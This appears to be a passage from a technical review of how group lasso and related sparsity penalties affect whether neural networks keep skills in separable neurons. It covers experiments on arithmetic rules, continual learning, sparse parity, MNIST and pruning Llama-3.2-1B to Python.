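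However, sharing between skills also saves weights. If two skills need the same intermediate step, computing it once gives a lower penalty than computing it twice. Under a group lasso, the penalty is also lower when skills use the same neuron, even if they have nothing in common.

### Why the group lasso favours shared neurons

Suppose one skill needs a weight of 1 on input $x_1$, and another needs a weight of 1 on input $x_2$. If each skill has its own neuron, the group lasso penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. If one neuron reads both inputs, its weight vector is $(1, 1)$ and the penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. If the groups also include outgoing weights of 1, the group lasso penalty is 2.83 for separate neurons and 2 for a shared one, which is the same ratio. These figures are calculated from the definitions of the penalties, not measured in an experiment.

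Sharing a neuron reduces the group lasso penalty more as the number of skills grows. With one weight of 1 per skill, $k$ skills add $k$ to the penalty in separate neurons but only $\sqrt{k}$ in a shared one. A smaller weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 in a neuron of its own, but only $\sqrt{1.01} - 1 \approx 0.005$ in a neuron that already has a weight of 1. Once one skill uses a neuron, the group lasso therefore does little to stop other skills from using it too.

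Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, describe the same tendency. Tousside, Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs*, write that group sparsity strongly promotes feature sharing. According to *SHELS* (2022), the group lasso removes lower-level neurons unless several higher-level groups share them.

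If the penalty favours sharing, only the task loss can separate the skills, which it does through interference. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 1 when either input is 1 and the other is 0, so its output does not show which input was present. This prevents the neuron from serving both skills if the inputs vary independently and the network has to give both answers at once, but not if the two inputs never occur together and the loss only includes the answer for the skill in use.

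Many cases lie in between. The neuron in the first section that stored two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$ had an expected error of $2p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of each feature. Two separate neurons would make no errors but have a higher group lasso penalty. With the weights held at 1 or −1 and $p = 0.1$, the totals are:

| Penalty strength | Two neurons | One shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | $0.020$ | $0.014 + 0.020 = 0.034$ |
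| $\lambda = 0.04$ | $0.080$ | $0.057 + 0.020 = 0.077$ |

Separate neurons have the lower total at the lower strength, but the shared neuron does at the higher strength. In general, separate neurons have the lower total only if sharing adds more than $0.59\lambda$ to the task loss, so a stronger group lasso can cause skills to share neurons. Under L1, the two arrangements have equal penalties, so separate neurons have the lower total whenever sharing causes any interference. A result obtained with L1 therefore may not hold for the group lasso.

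### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, penalising individual weights. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to take two seven-bit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculate the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The network gives all five answers for every input, each in its own block of seven outputs. This design favours separation, because a hidden neuron that mixes two calculations can cause errors on any input.

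The rules seem to compete for capacity. In a short benchmark with three runs, networks trained on all five rules got 76.4% of the bits right, while separate networks for each rule got 86.8%. But the separate networks had five times as many weights in total.

The penalty is the sum, over all weight matrices, of each matrix's mean $\lvert w\rvert^\gamma$, apart from a tiny constant. Shi and colleagues compared exponents of 0.5, 1 (L1) and 2 (squared L2). Because the penalty averages within each matrix, it pulls weights in small matrices toward zero more strongly. With L1, the pull on each of the 4,200 weights in the first matrix is about 21 times as strong as on each of the 90,000 weights between two hidden layers.

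After training, they looked for the weights that each rule depends on:

1. They set one weight to zero and measured the average squared change in each rule's seven outputs. They then restored it and repeated this for every other weight.
2. For each rule and each weight matrix, they selected the weights with scores in the top quarter, leaving out any with a score of practically zero. The selected weights are the rule's mask.
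3. They kept one rule's mask and set all other weights to zero in every matrix at once, including the output weights. The biases stayed as they were.

They call the network that remains after the third step a functional token. The masks of different rules can share weights.

### How specialised the weights became

The specialisation score $M$ measures how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. The importance scores are first adjusted for the size of each rule's outputs and set to zero outside its mask. If $p_r$ is rule $r$'s share of a weight's total importance, the weight's score is

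$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5},$$

and $M$ is the average of $z$, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, and a weight that matters equally to all five scores 0. Equal importance to two rules gives 0.375.

Without a penalty, the median $M$ over 30 networks was 0.278 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.375 for the second and 0.277 for the third. With L1 at strength 1, it was 0.440 for the second layer and 0.481 for the third. At strength 5, the third layer reached 0.883, which is the score of a weight with about 95% of its importance for one rule and 5% for another. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. (These strengths are five times the coefficient in the training loss, so strength 5 means $\lambda = 1$.)

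Specialisation in the third layer developed gradually. At strength 5, $M$ was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data and 0.883 after 5,000. The second layer reached intermediate values and stayed there. The first layer remained weakly specialised, even though the pull on its weights was strongest.

The form of the penalty also mattered. At strength 5, exponents of 0.5 and 1 produced small masks that preserved their rules well. Squared L2 produced much larger masks, lower accuracy on the rule being kept, and less specialisation in the deeper layers. This is good evidence that a penalty which creates zeros has an effect that shrinking alone does not.

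The penalty acts on single weights, but the result for the third layer can also be read as a result about neurons. A weight into a third-layer neuron can affect the answers only through that neuron's outgoing weights. If the output layer is linear, as is usual, zeroing any one of the neuron's incoming weights changes the five rules' outputs in the same proportions. Before masking, all the weights into a given neuron therefore have the same shares $p_r$. A high $M$ in this layer means that the most important neurons send their output mainly to one rule. This reasoning does not apply to earlier layers, where a neuron's output can reach every rule by many routes.

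The network therefore seems to use separate neurons for each rule near the output and shared computation in earlier layers. Deleting a rule only near the output might leave it easy to relearn.

### Keeping only one rule's weights

Shi and colleagues measured relative accuracy, which is the masked network's accuracy on a rule divided by the full network's accuracy on the same rule. Across 30 networks, masks for single rules preserved much of the accuracy on their own rule and reduced it on the others. Combined masks for several rules also worked better on those rules than on the rest.

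A network that has completely lost a rule still has a relative accuracy well above zero, because the program scores each bit separately and random guesses are right about half the time. If the full network gets 90% of the bits right, guessing gives a relative accuracy of about 0.56. Guessing does even better on squares, because the second-lowest bit of a square is always zero.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times the usual weight in the training loss, then subtracted each mask's average relative accuracy on the other four rules from its relative accuracy on its own. This gap was about 0.16 to 0.19 with extra weight on $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, and much smaller with extra weight on $a^2$ or $b^2$. Complete separation in a network that is 90% accurate would give a gap of about 0.44. Either the masks worked fairly well on each other's rules, or the full networks in this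 experiment were not much more accurate than guessing.

Giving one rule extra weight also had inconsistent effects on accuracy. When that rule was $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, accuracy rose on all five rules. When it was $a^2$ or $b^2$, accuracy rose on that rule but fell on average on the other four. When it was addition, accuracy fell on addition and, on average, on the other four. Extra weight during training is therefore not a dependable way to isolate a skill.

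The general pattern held for other tasks. Shi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on five logical operations, such as AND and XOR, and on arithmetic with pairs of handwritten digits. They also trained a small transformer on the original arithmetic rules. It had two attention blocks and represented each number as a 32-dimensional vector. In 23 runs, its masks again preserved their own rules better than the others, though the margin varied by rule.

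The arithmetic, logic and digit experiments used the same held-out examples to choose the masks and to test them, so some of the preserved accuracy may come from choosing weights that happened to suit those examples.

### Connecting the parts in a new way

Using a mask on new inputs is a stronger test of whether it contains a working skill. Shi and colleagues rebuilt $a(a+b)$ from masks for simpler rules, without further training. In one version, the addition mask computed $a+b$, and the researchers rounded its outputs to bits and gave them to the multiplication mask together with $a$. In the other, separate masks computed $a^2$ and $ab$, and the addition mask added the results.

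At strengths 5 and 10, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$. This supports the claim that the masks are sufficient for their rules, given the biases left in place. However, the full network's accuracy on this rule was as low as 78% in one run, so matching it is not a demanding test.

The test also worked in networks trained without a penalty, so reuse did not depend on the penalty, although masks were much larger without it. Each mask was a separate copy of the network, and the experimenters supplied the connections between copies, which a network would still have to learn itself.

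### A theory with separate coefficients

To explain why L1 and squared L2 gave different results, Shi and colleagues replace the network with a linear model. Every task combines the same list of features, but each task $r$ has its own coefficients $\beta_r$, only a few of which are nonzero:

$$Y_r = X\beta_r + \varepsilon_r.$$

An L1 penalty provably selects exactly the features each task needs if four conditions hold. The needed features must be distinguishable from each other, and their coefficients must be large enough to stay nonzero despite the noise and the penalty. The penalty must be strong enough to keep noise from giving unneeded features nonzero coefficients, and no unneeded feature may resemble the needed ones too closely.

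For example, suppose a task needs two uncorrelated features, both with positive coefficients, and an unneeded feature has correlation $c$ with each. The last condition then requires $2c < 1$. It holds for a correlation of 0.4 but fails for 0.6, because at 0.6 the unneeded feature can substitute for both needed ones at once. Shi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why specialisation grows with depth. Early features may overlap too much for the penalty to separate them, while later layers make them more distinct.

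For exponents below 1, the proof shows only that a local minimum with the right zeros exists, not that training finds it. The penalty used in practice also includes a tiny constant, so this part of the proof does not apply to it directly.

A more basic limitation is that each task has its own coefficients in the linear model, so the problem splits into five independent regressions, whereas the tasks in the network share hidden weights. The theorem gives conditions for finding the features each task depends on, but two tasks could depend on exactly the same features. The theorem therefore does not show that a penalty separates tasks, and Shi and colleagues present it only as a local argument about a simplified model.

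### Deletion is still untested

Shi and colleagues scored weights by deleting them one at a time, and they kept whole masks while deleting everything else. They did not delete one rule's mask from an otherwise intact network and check performance on the other four rules.

Their closest test of removal was to keep only the weights selected by the combined masks of several rules. Keeping four masks deletes any weight that mattered only to the fifth rule. The network did worse on omitted rules than on those it kept, as successful removal requires. But this procedure also deletes every weight that no mask selected, and it keeps any weights the omitted rule shares with the others.

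Deleting a mask directly could do more damage, because it would also remove the shared weights. Without a penalty, each mask contains about a quarter of the weights, so the five masks add up to more than the whole network and must overlap. The penalty makes masks much smaller, but the first layer still serves several rules. Deletion could also fail to remove a rule completely, because scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant pathways, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test how quickly a network relearns an omitted rule.

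These results support the second claim, that surviving parts correspond to skills, for single weights in small networks and probably for neurons in the last hidden layer. They do not establish it for a penalty on whole neurons, which the earlier calculation suggests would favour more sharing.

### Penalties that discourage sharing

One way to remove that bias is to change the penalty. Yoon and Hwang (2017), in *Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks*, use exclusive sparsity, which makes weights compete for features. It adds up the absolute weights within each group and squares the total:

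$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \Bigl(\sum_{i \in g} \lvert w_i\rvert\Bigr)^2.$$

If each neuron's incoming weights form a group, the two skills from the earlier example have these penalties:

| Penalty | Separate neurons | One shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 2 | 1.41 |
| L1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exclusive sparsity | 2 | 4 |

Exclusive sparsity pulls each weight toward zero with a strength of $2\lambda$ times the total absolute weight in its group. The pull is therefore strong on a weak connection in a neuron with many strong ones. But as the whole neuron shrinks, the pull shrinks too, as it does with squared L2. Exclusive sparsity can therefore remove connections within neurons but is poor at removing entire neurons.

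Ming and Ding describe a similar problem in feature selection, where each group holds one feature's weights for all the classes. Exclusive sparsity cannot screen out irrelevant features because it leaves every feature assigned to at least one class, so they add a group penalty to remove them. Yoon and Hwang also combine the two penalties, so that training promotes both sharing and competition. On several public datasets, their networks were more compact than the original networks and performed better. Their aim was to remove redundant features, which is different from removing a skill.

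Tousside and colleagues vary the mixture of group lasso and exclusive sparsity with depth. In a network whose $L$ convolutional layers are numbered from 0, layer $i$ has weight $\psi_i = 1 - i/(L-1)$ on the group lasso and $(1-\psi_i)/2$ on exclusive sparsity, so the first layer has only the group lasso and the last has only exclusive sparsity. They reason that image classes need the same simple features but different complex ones. Shi's networks developed a similar division between early and late layers, although their penalty had the same form in every layer.

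Tousside and colleagues also write that exclusive sparsity makes filters as different as possible, but their formula does not ensure this. It treats each filter as its own group, so two identical filters have the same penalty as two different filters with the same total weight. Filters would compete for an input only if a group contained all the weights applied to that input.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2017), in *SplitNet*, separate classes more directly. Their network learns to divide into branches, each with its own classes and features, while it learns the weights. The number of branches is fixed in advance. Let $P_g$ and $Q_g$ be diagonal matrices that give each feature's and each class's degree of membership in branch $g$. As the formulas in a presentation of Kim and colleagues show, the penalty on a weight matrix $W$ is

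$$\sum_g \Bigl(\sum_i \bigl\lVert((I-P_g)WQ_g)_{i*}\bigr\rVert + \sum_j \bigl\lVert(P_gW(I-Q_g))_{*j}\bigr\rVert\Bigr),$$

where $i*$ means row $i$ and $*j$ means column $j$. The first part covers weights from features outside a branch to classes inside it, and the second covers weights in the other direction. This is a group lasso, but only on connections that cross between branches. Once the memberships are definite, weights inside a branch are exempt from it.

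The network could avoid this penalty by putting everything in one branch, so the training objective has two more terms. One is lowest when no feature or class belongs to more than one branch. The other is the sum of the squared branch sizes. For ten features, it is $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$ if two branches have five each, but 100 if one branch has all ten.

The result is a tree in which the lower layers are shared and the upper layers split into branches with no connections between them. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report that these networks match or exceed the accuracy of the originals with far fewer parameters. They designed the method to save parameters and to run the branches on separate processors.

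The same structure should make it safe to delete a branch, because no connections cross between branches and removing one cannot change the scores for classes in the others. But classes in the same branch still share neurons, so the network does not separate every class from every other. Deleting a branch also leaves the shared lower layers in place.

### Reserving neurons for later tasks

Continual learning separates skills in time, because the network loses access to each task's data before starting the next. Ordinary training then overwrites weights that earlier tasks need, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A group lasso can help by leaving some neurons free for later tasks. *SHELS* uses it to reserve neurons for new classes.

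Jung, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning with Node-Importance based Adaptive Group Sparse Regularization*, combine this with a second group penalty that protects neurons already in use. If $w_n$ holds a neuron's incoming weights and $\hat{w}_n$ their values after the previous task, the loss for a new task is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \mu\sum_{n\ \text{unused}} \lVert w_n\rVert + \lambda\sum_{n\ \text{used}} \Omega_n\lVert w_n - \hat{w}_n\rVert.$$

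The first penalty keeps neurons at zero unless the new task needs them. The second keeps neurons that earlier tasks use at their old weights unless the new task needs to change them. With proximal updates, a change smaller than the threshold is set to zero, and the neuron returns to exactly its old weights. The importance $\Omega_n$ is the neuron's average activation on the latest task plus 0.9 times its previous importance, so more active neurons are harder to change.

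After each task, Jung and colleagues set the outgoing weights of unused neurons to zero, so that later changes to those neurons cannot affect the ones in use. They then give some of the unused neurons new random incoming weights, because these neurons cannot start learning again by themselves. Without these two steps, part of the network stayed unused no matter how many tasks followed.

The method worked well on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, with almost no forgetting. On eight Atari games learned in sequence, its total reward was about three times that of two established continual learning methods and about five times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

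The sparsity penalty is only partly responsible for this kind of result. Tousside and colleagues used a similar pair of penalties and tested removing each one. On 11 tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 74.5% with both, 69.1% without the sparsity penalty and 41.9% without the penalty on changes, so protecting the old neurons mattered much more than emptying new ones. The experiment removed group and exclusive sparsity together, so it does not show which of them helped.

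In Jung's method, the neurons added for a new task receive input from older neurons but don't feed into them. If the older weights stay exactly frozen, deleting the newest task's neurons should leave all earlier tasks unchanged, but deleting the first task's neurons could damage every later task that builds on them. Skills could therefore be removed safely only from newest to oldest.

Jung and colleagues deleted neurons to check their importance scores. Removing the neurons with the highest scores disrupted the network's predictions much more than removing random neurons or those with the lowest scores. They did not delete one task's neurons and compare how much accuracy that task lost with how much the others lost.

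## Narrowing a trained network with a group lasso

In the multitask experiments, networks learned several skills at once and the penalty acted on all of them. Shi and colleagues had to work out afterwards which weights served which rule. Michaud and colleagues start with a trained network, choose one of its skills to keep, and train it further on that skill alone with a group lasso.

Their procedure has four steps:

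1. Train the network on examples of the skill to keep, minimising $L + \lambda R$ with one group per neuron.
2. Score each neuron by how much ablating it changes the loss on that skill.
3. Delete neurons, starting with the lowest score, until the network is small enough.
4. Train the pruned network on the same skill without the penalty, to recover lost performance.

No step uses examples of the unwanted skills, so the experimenter does not have to list everything the network should forget. However, the procedure does not show whether the network has forgotten those skills.

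### Why the other skills fade

If a neuron serves only an unwanted skill, changing it does not affect the loss on the kept skill, so only the penalty acts on it. Each plain gradient step shortens the neuron's weight vector by the learning rate times the penalty strength, $\eta\lambda$, however long the vector is. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the vector shrinks by 0.001 per step, so one of length 2 reaches zero after 2,000 steps. Squared L2 with the same settings multiplies the length by 0.998 at each step, which leaves a length of 0.036 after 2,000 steps.

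A neuron that the kept skill depends on also shrinks at first. As it shrinks, the loss gradient grows until it balances the penalty, and the neuron settles at a shorter length.

Neurons that serve both skills are the difficult case, because the unwanted skill fades there too but its weights never reach exactly zero. The penalty pulls on a single weight $w_i$ with strength $\lambda\lvert w_i\rvert/\lVert w\rVert$. If the kept skill holds the neuron's norm $\lVert w\rVert$ at 2, a weight that matters only to the unwanted skill loses $\eta\lambda/2$, or 0.05%, of its size at each step. About 37% of it remains after 2,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000.

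The choice of optimiser changes these figures. Adam, which Michaud and colleagues use for their first experiments, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. If a steady pull from the penalty is the only gradient on a weight, this ratio is about 1, so the weight moves toward zero by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.2 reaches zero in about 200 steps. Noise in the loss gradient increases the typical size, so the weight shrinks more slowly and at a rate that depends on $\lambda$.

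Even without a penalty, training on one skill can damage the others through catastrophic forgetting. To distinguish this damage from damage caused by the penalty, an experimenter needs a control run with the same data and number of steps but with $\lambda = 0$.

### Ablation and attribution scores

To compute ablation scores, a program has to run the network again for every neuron. This is easy for a network with a few hundred neurons, but Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has more than 130,000 in its MLP blocks. For large networks, Michaud and colleagues estimate the change in the loss from its gradient:

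$$\hat{s}_g = \Bigl|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta_g^{*} - \theta)\Bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\Bigr|.$$

They call this the attribution score. One gradient calculation is enough to score every group.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps its current slope as the group's weights shrink to zero, which can be badly wrong. If a group has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $(w-2)^2$, the slope at $w = 2$ is zero, so the attribution score is zero, but deleting the weight would raise the loss by 4. In a network that has converged on the kept skill, the slope is close to zero for every group. The group lasso helps by keeping the slope from vanishing at surviving groups, so their attribution scores approach $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$, the quantity that Duersch and colleagues call utility.

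Both scores use absolute values, so a neuron whose deletion would lower the loss by 0.1 ranks as high as one whose deletion would raise it by 0.1. The procedure also scores neurons one at a time, so it may delete two neurons that can each compensate for the other's deletion. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning strategy might separate skills better.

### A task with known parts

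Compositional multitask sparse parity is a task invented to study narrowing under controlled conditions, with skills that build on each other in a known way. Each input is a string of control bits followed by a string of random task bits. Each control bit belongs to a subtask with a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and no two sets overlap. The network must take the bits at the positions of every subtask whose control bit is on and output their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is trained only on strings and their answers, so it has to learn the positions.

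For example, an input might have three control bits and the nine task bits 110001110. Subtask 0 reads positions 1, 4 and 8, subtask 1 reads positions 2, 5 and 9, and subtask 2 reads positions 3, 6 and 7.

| Input | Subtasks switched on | Bits to read | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 110001110 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 010 110001110 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 110 110001110 | 0 and 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

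Michaud and colleagues call an input atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are. They write {0} for the first subtask and {0,1} for the composite of the first two. The answer to a composite input is the parity of the atomic answers. In the last row, the atomic answers are 0 and 1, which contain an odd number of ones, so the composite answer is 1. A network that can already compute the atomic parities can therefore combine them without reading all six bits again.

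Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help. Someone who knows 15 of 16 relevant bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer. The number of possibilities also grows very fast, from 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64 to nearly 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

### Why training on one skill from scratch can fail

Michaud and colleagues show that the simplest way to get a narrow network, training a new one on only the desired skill, can fail. They used 64 task bits and four subtasks that each depend on four bits, so the composite {0,1,2,3} depends on 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons.

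When the training data contained the four atomic subtasks and the composite in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. Each batch contained 2,000 composite examples in both cases, so the difference was not due to the successful networks seeing more composite examples per batch.

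The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. The network then learns four parities of four bits and a further parity of the four results, and never has to find all 16 positions at once. Tests of depth support this:

| Network | Parameters | Runs that learned the composite, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 128 neurons | 25,602 | 27 |
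| One hidden layer of 128 neurons | 9,090 | 19 |
| One hidden layer of 361 neurons | 25,633 | 16 |

The two-layer networks also learned much faster, and the last row shows that this was not because they had more parameters. But atomic examples also helped networks with one hidden layer, which cannot build up the answer in this way, so some of the benefit of broad training must have another cause.

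The strength of such effects depends on how often each task appears. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the parity task to a tree, in which each task below the root combines its parent's answer with the parity of a few more bits. In their theory, the time needed to learn a computation is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already compute, and inversely proportional to the share of examples that require it. When the lower tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, networks learned most of the lower tasks first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the parents. A broad network may therefore not be organized in the same hierarchy as its tasks.

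Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad collection of text. For language models, a simpler obstacle is that specialised data may be too scarce to teach the language. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a randomly initialised model on their specialised instruction data alone. It never learned to produce basic language and scored close to 0%.

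### Pruning the parity network without a penalty

If a narrow network cannot learn its skill from scratch, the alternative is to extract one from a broad network that has already learned it. Michaud and colleagues tested this with 18 task bits and six subtasks of three bits each. The networks learned two families of skills: {0}, {1}, {2} and their composite {0,1,2}, and {3}, {4}, {5} and their composite {3,4,5}. The two families depend on different inputs, so they are about as easy to separate as two skills can be. The researchers aimed to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}.

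Ordinary training did not separate the two families of subtasks. The trained networks had dense connections with no obvious structure, and some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks in both families. Deleting the neurons with the lowest scores on {0,1,2} soon reduced accuracy on {0,1,2}.

Another 1,000 steps of training on {0,1,2} restored that accuracy in much smaller networks. That is far too few steps to learn the composite from scratch on composite examples alone, so much of the mechanism for it must have survived the pruning.

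Pruning for {0,1,2} often left some of the mechanisms for {3,4,5} intact. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on {0,1,2}. In many networks they could also recover part of the performance on {3,4,5}, though how much varied greatly with the random seed. In some networks the same pruning completely removed the ability to classify {3,4,5}, so the two families must have ended up in fairly separate neurons by chance.

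### Pruning after the penalty

Michaud and colleagues then trained the network on {0,1,2} with a group lasso of strength 0.001, for 10,000 steps of 2,000 examples each, and scored and pruned the neurons again. The penalised network had far fewer connections. They could prune more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, but they could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

This is the best evidence so far that a group lasso can help remove a skill, because the penalty acts on whole neurons and the experiment measures both the kept skill and the unwanted one. The group lasso tends to make skills share neurons, but that is not an obstacle here, because the penalty only has to eliminate whatever {0,1,2} does not need and does not have to sort the skills into separate neurons. However, the procedure produces a network with one skill, rather than a general network from which someone can later delete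 a skill of their choice.

Michaud and colleagues ran the procedure with five seeds at each of five network widths, but they show the spread across seeds only for the unpenalised networks. Some of those networks lost {3,4,5} under plain pruning, so a result from one penalised network is weak evidence of how often the penalty changes the outcome.

They also report no control run with the same narrow training and no penalty. The nearest substitute is the recovery training of the unpenalised networks, which often left part of {3,4,5} in place. However, it lasted 1,000 steps and used 5 million examples, compared with 10,000 steps and 20 million examples for the penalised training. There is some reason to think a control would have kept most of {3,4,5}. The networks already solved {0,1,2} before the narrow training began, so the loss gradient was small and would have changed the weights little.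 The penalty is therefore more likely than the narrow training to have removed {3,4,5}, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

In language models, narrow training alone leaves other abilities in place. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on medical instructions and measured how often they gave harmful answers to harmful questions. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the rate on one set of questions rose from 2% to 9%, and from 18% to 60% when the questions came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The medical training made the models less likely to refuse but did not remove the knowledge they needed to give harmful answers.

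### Whether the parity skill was really gone

A relearning test would train the narrowed network on examples of {3,4,5} and compare its progress with that of a network that never had the skill. Michaud and colleagues mention trying to recover {3,4,5}, but the only recovery training they describe uses examples of {0,1,2}. Such training can restore some of {3,4,5} indirectly, for example by correcting shared neurons that the pruning disrupted, but it doesn't measure how fast the skill would return if the network were trained on it directly.

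That test is particularly relevant here because the control bits for subtasks 3, 4 and 5 are zero in every example of {0,1,2}. The loss gradient on a weight from an input is proportional to that input, so the weights from these control bits get no loss gradient, and the penalty shrinks them unopposed. Without those weights, the network cannot detect that a question is about {3,4,5}. It would fail such questions even if it could still compute every parity involved, which would be suppression.

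The penalty also shrinks the weights on the task bits for {3,4,5}, so the computation itself may well have disappeared too. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases.

In the parity experiments, networks learn a composite task much faster when the data include its atomic subtasks. This suggests that a demanding relearning test would train the narrowed network on {3}, {4} and {5} as well as {3,4,5}. Michaud and colleagues do not report whether the narrowed network could still solve these atomic subtasks. If it could, it might relearn the composite quickly.

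A network can need much less training to relearn a lost skill than to learn one it never had. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) studied models of SMILES, a text notation for molecules. Models that had never learned to close the rings in a molecule needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn this as models from which the skill had been removed.

### Even digits

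Michaud and colleagues next tested the method on MNIST. The skill to keep was recognising even digits, and the starting network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and an accuracy of 98.7% on all ten digits. The goal was a smaller network with at least 97% accuracy on even digits. They compared four ways of getting there by the number of neurons left and the number of training examples needed:

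- training a small network from scratch on even digits
- distillation, in which a small network learns to match the output probabilities of the large one
- pruning the large network gradually under a group lasso
- pruning the large network at once by attribution score, followed by recovery training.

Distillation used a temperature of 20, which means dividing the network's raw scores by 20 before turning them into probabilities. If two digits have scores of 10 and 5, the odds between them are 148 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 1.28 to 1 at 20. The small network can then learn from the large network's ranking of the wrong answers as well as its top choice.

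The group lasso version differed from the one for parity. The penalty strength ranged from 0.001 to 0.008, and the program deleted neurons during training as soon as their length fell below 0.05. Once the network reached its target size, the researchers removed the penalty and continued training until accuracy recovered.

For a given number of neurons, both pruning methods reached 97% with fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. The advantage was largest for the bigger of the small networks. Aggressive pruning also reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other two methods did not. Each point in the comparison is an average over ten runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, the comparison does not count the training of the original large network.

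The group lasso was highly sensitive to its settings. The best approach was often to prune quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy, and then train without the penalty. The group lasso therefore seems more like a fast way to delete neurons than a gentle way to reorganise the network, and restoring accuracy depends more on the later training.

Michaud and colleagues did not test the small networks on odd digits. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because training only on even digits teaches the output layer never to predict 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Accuracy on odd digits could therefore fall to zero even if the hidden neurons still distinguished 3s from 7s. A probe on those neurons, or a short round of training on odd digits, would show whether they did.

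### Python in a language model

The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B, and the skill to keep was predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. When the researchers deleted MLP neurons from the original model, its loss on Python rose quickly. After training on Python with a group lasso, deleting the same share of neurons raised the loss less, although the loss before pruning was slightly higher.

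It is not clear how much of this was due to the penalty. *Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark's collection of trained models, lists runs of 70,000 steps at penalty strengths of 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001, but none at zero. Their paper compares the results with the original model, which had no further training on Python. The learning rate was also only 0.000002. In plain gradient descent, even the strongest penalty would have reduced the norm of a neuron's parameter vector by only 0.00014 over the whole run, assuming the loss gradient did not oppose it. The penalty could therefore have had a sizeable effect only if the optimiser rescaled gradients, as Adam does.

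After pruning between 30% and 80% of the neurons, the researchers recovered the lost performance by training the models further on Python. This also worked for a model they had pruned without first training it with the penalty. Penalised training took three days for each setting on an A100 GPU, and recovery training took one day. The researchers therefore concluded that pruning followed by recovery training was more efficient overall, and dropped the group lasso from their remaining comparisons.

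Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) later found a similar advantage for the simple approach in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed whole layers from four small language models and tested a method that uses 21 short trial runs to plan the mix of data for recovery training. With the same amount of final training, planning sometimes helped. But an unplanned, even mix matched or beat every planned version when it was given as many extra tokens as the trial runs had used. Any preparation for pruning, including a group lasso, therefore has to help more than the same amount of extra recovery training would.

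Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning and recovery with two other ways of building a small Python model. They trained nine models from scratch, with 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For pruning, they deleted 50% to 95% of the neurons of Llama-3.2-1B and 50% to 90% of its residual-stream dimensions. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models had a much lower loss than either alternative. They call this conclusion tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model size. The comparison also assumes that someone has already trained the general model.

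### Random pruning worked almost as well

If Llama had separate neurons for Python, deleting the neurons with the lowest scores should work much better than deleting neurons at random. Michaud and colleagues compared the two methods, removing half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions in each case. Pruning by score gave a lower loss at first, but recovery training closed the gap. After 5,365 steps, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301.

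Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the features Python needs are spread across the model's neurons, so that there is no set of "Python" neurons to keep, or at least none that attribution scores can find. The second possibility deserves some weight because, on a batch of Python files, the logarithms of attribution and ablation scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions. Choosing dimensions by score was therefore already close to choosing them at random. The scores were reasonably good for neurons, so the result is more informative about neurons than about dimensions.

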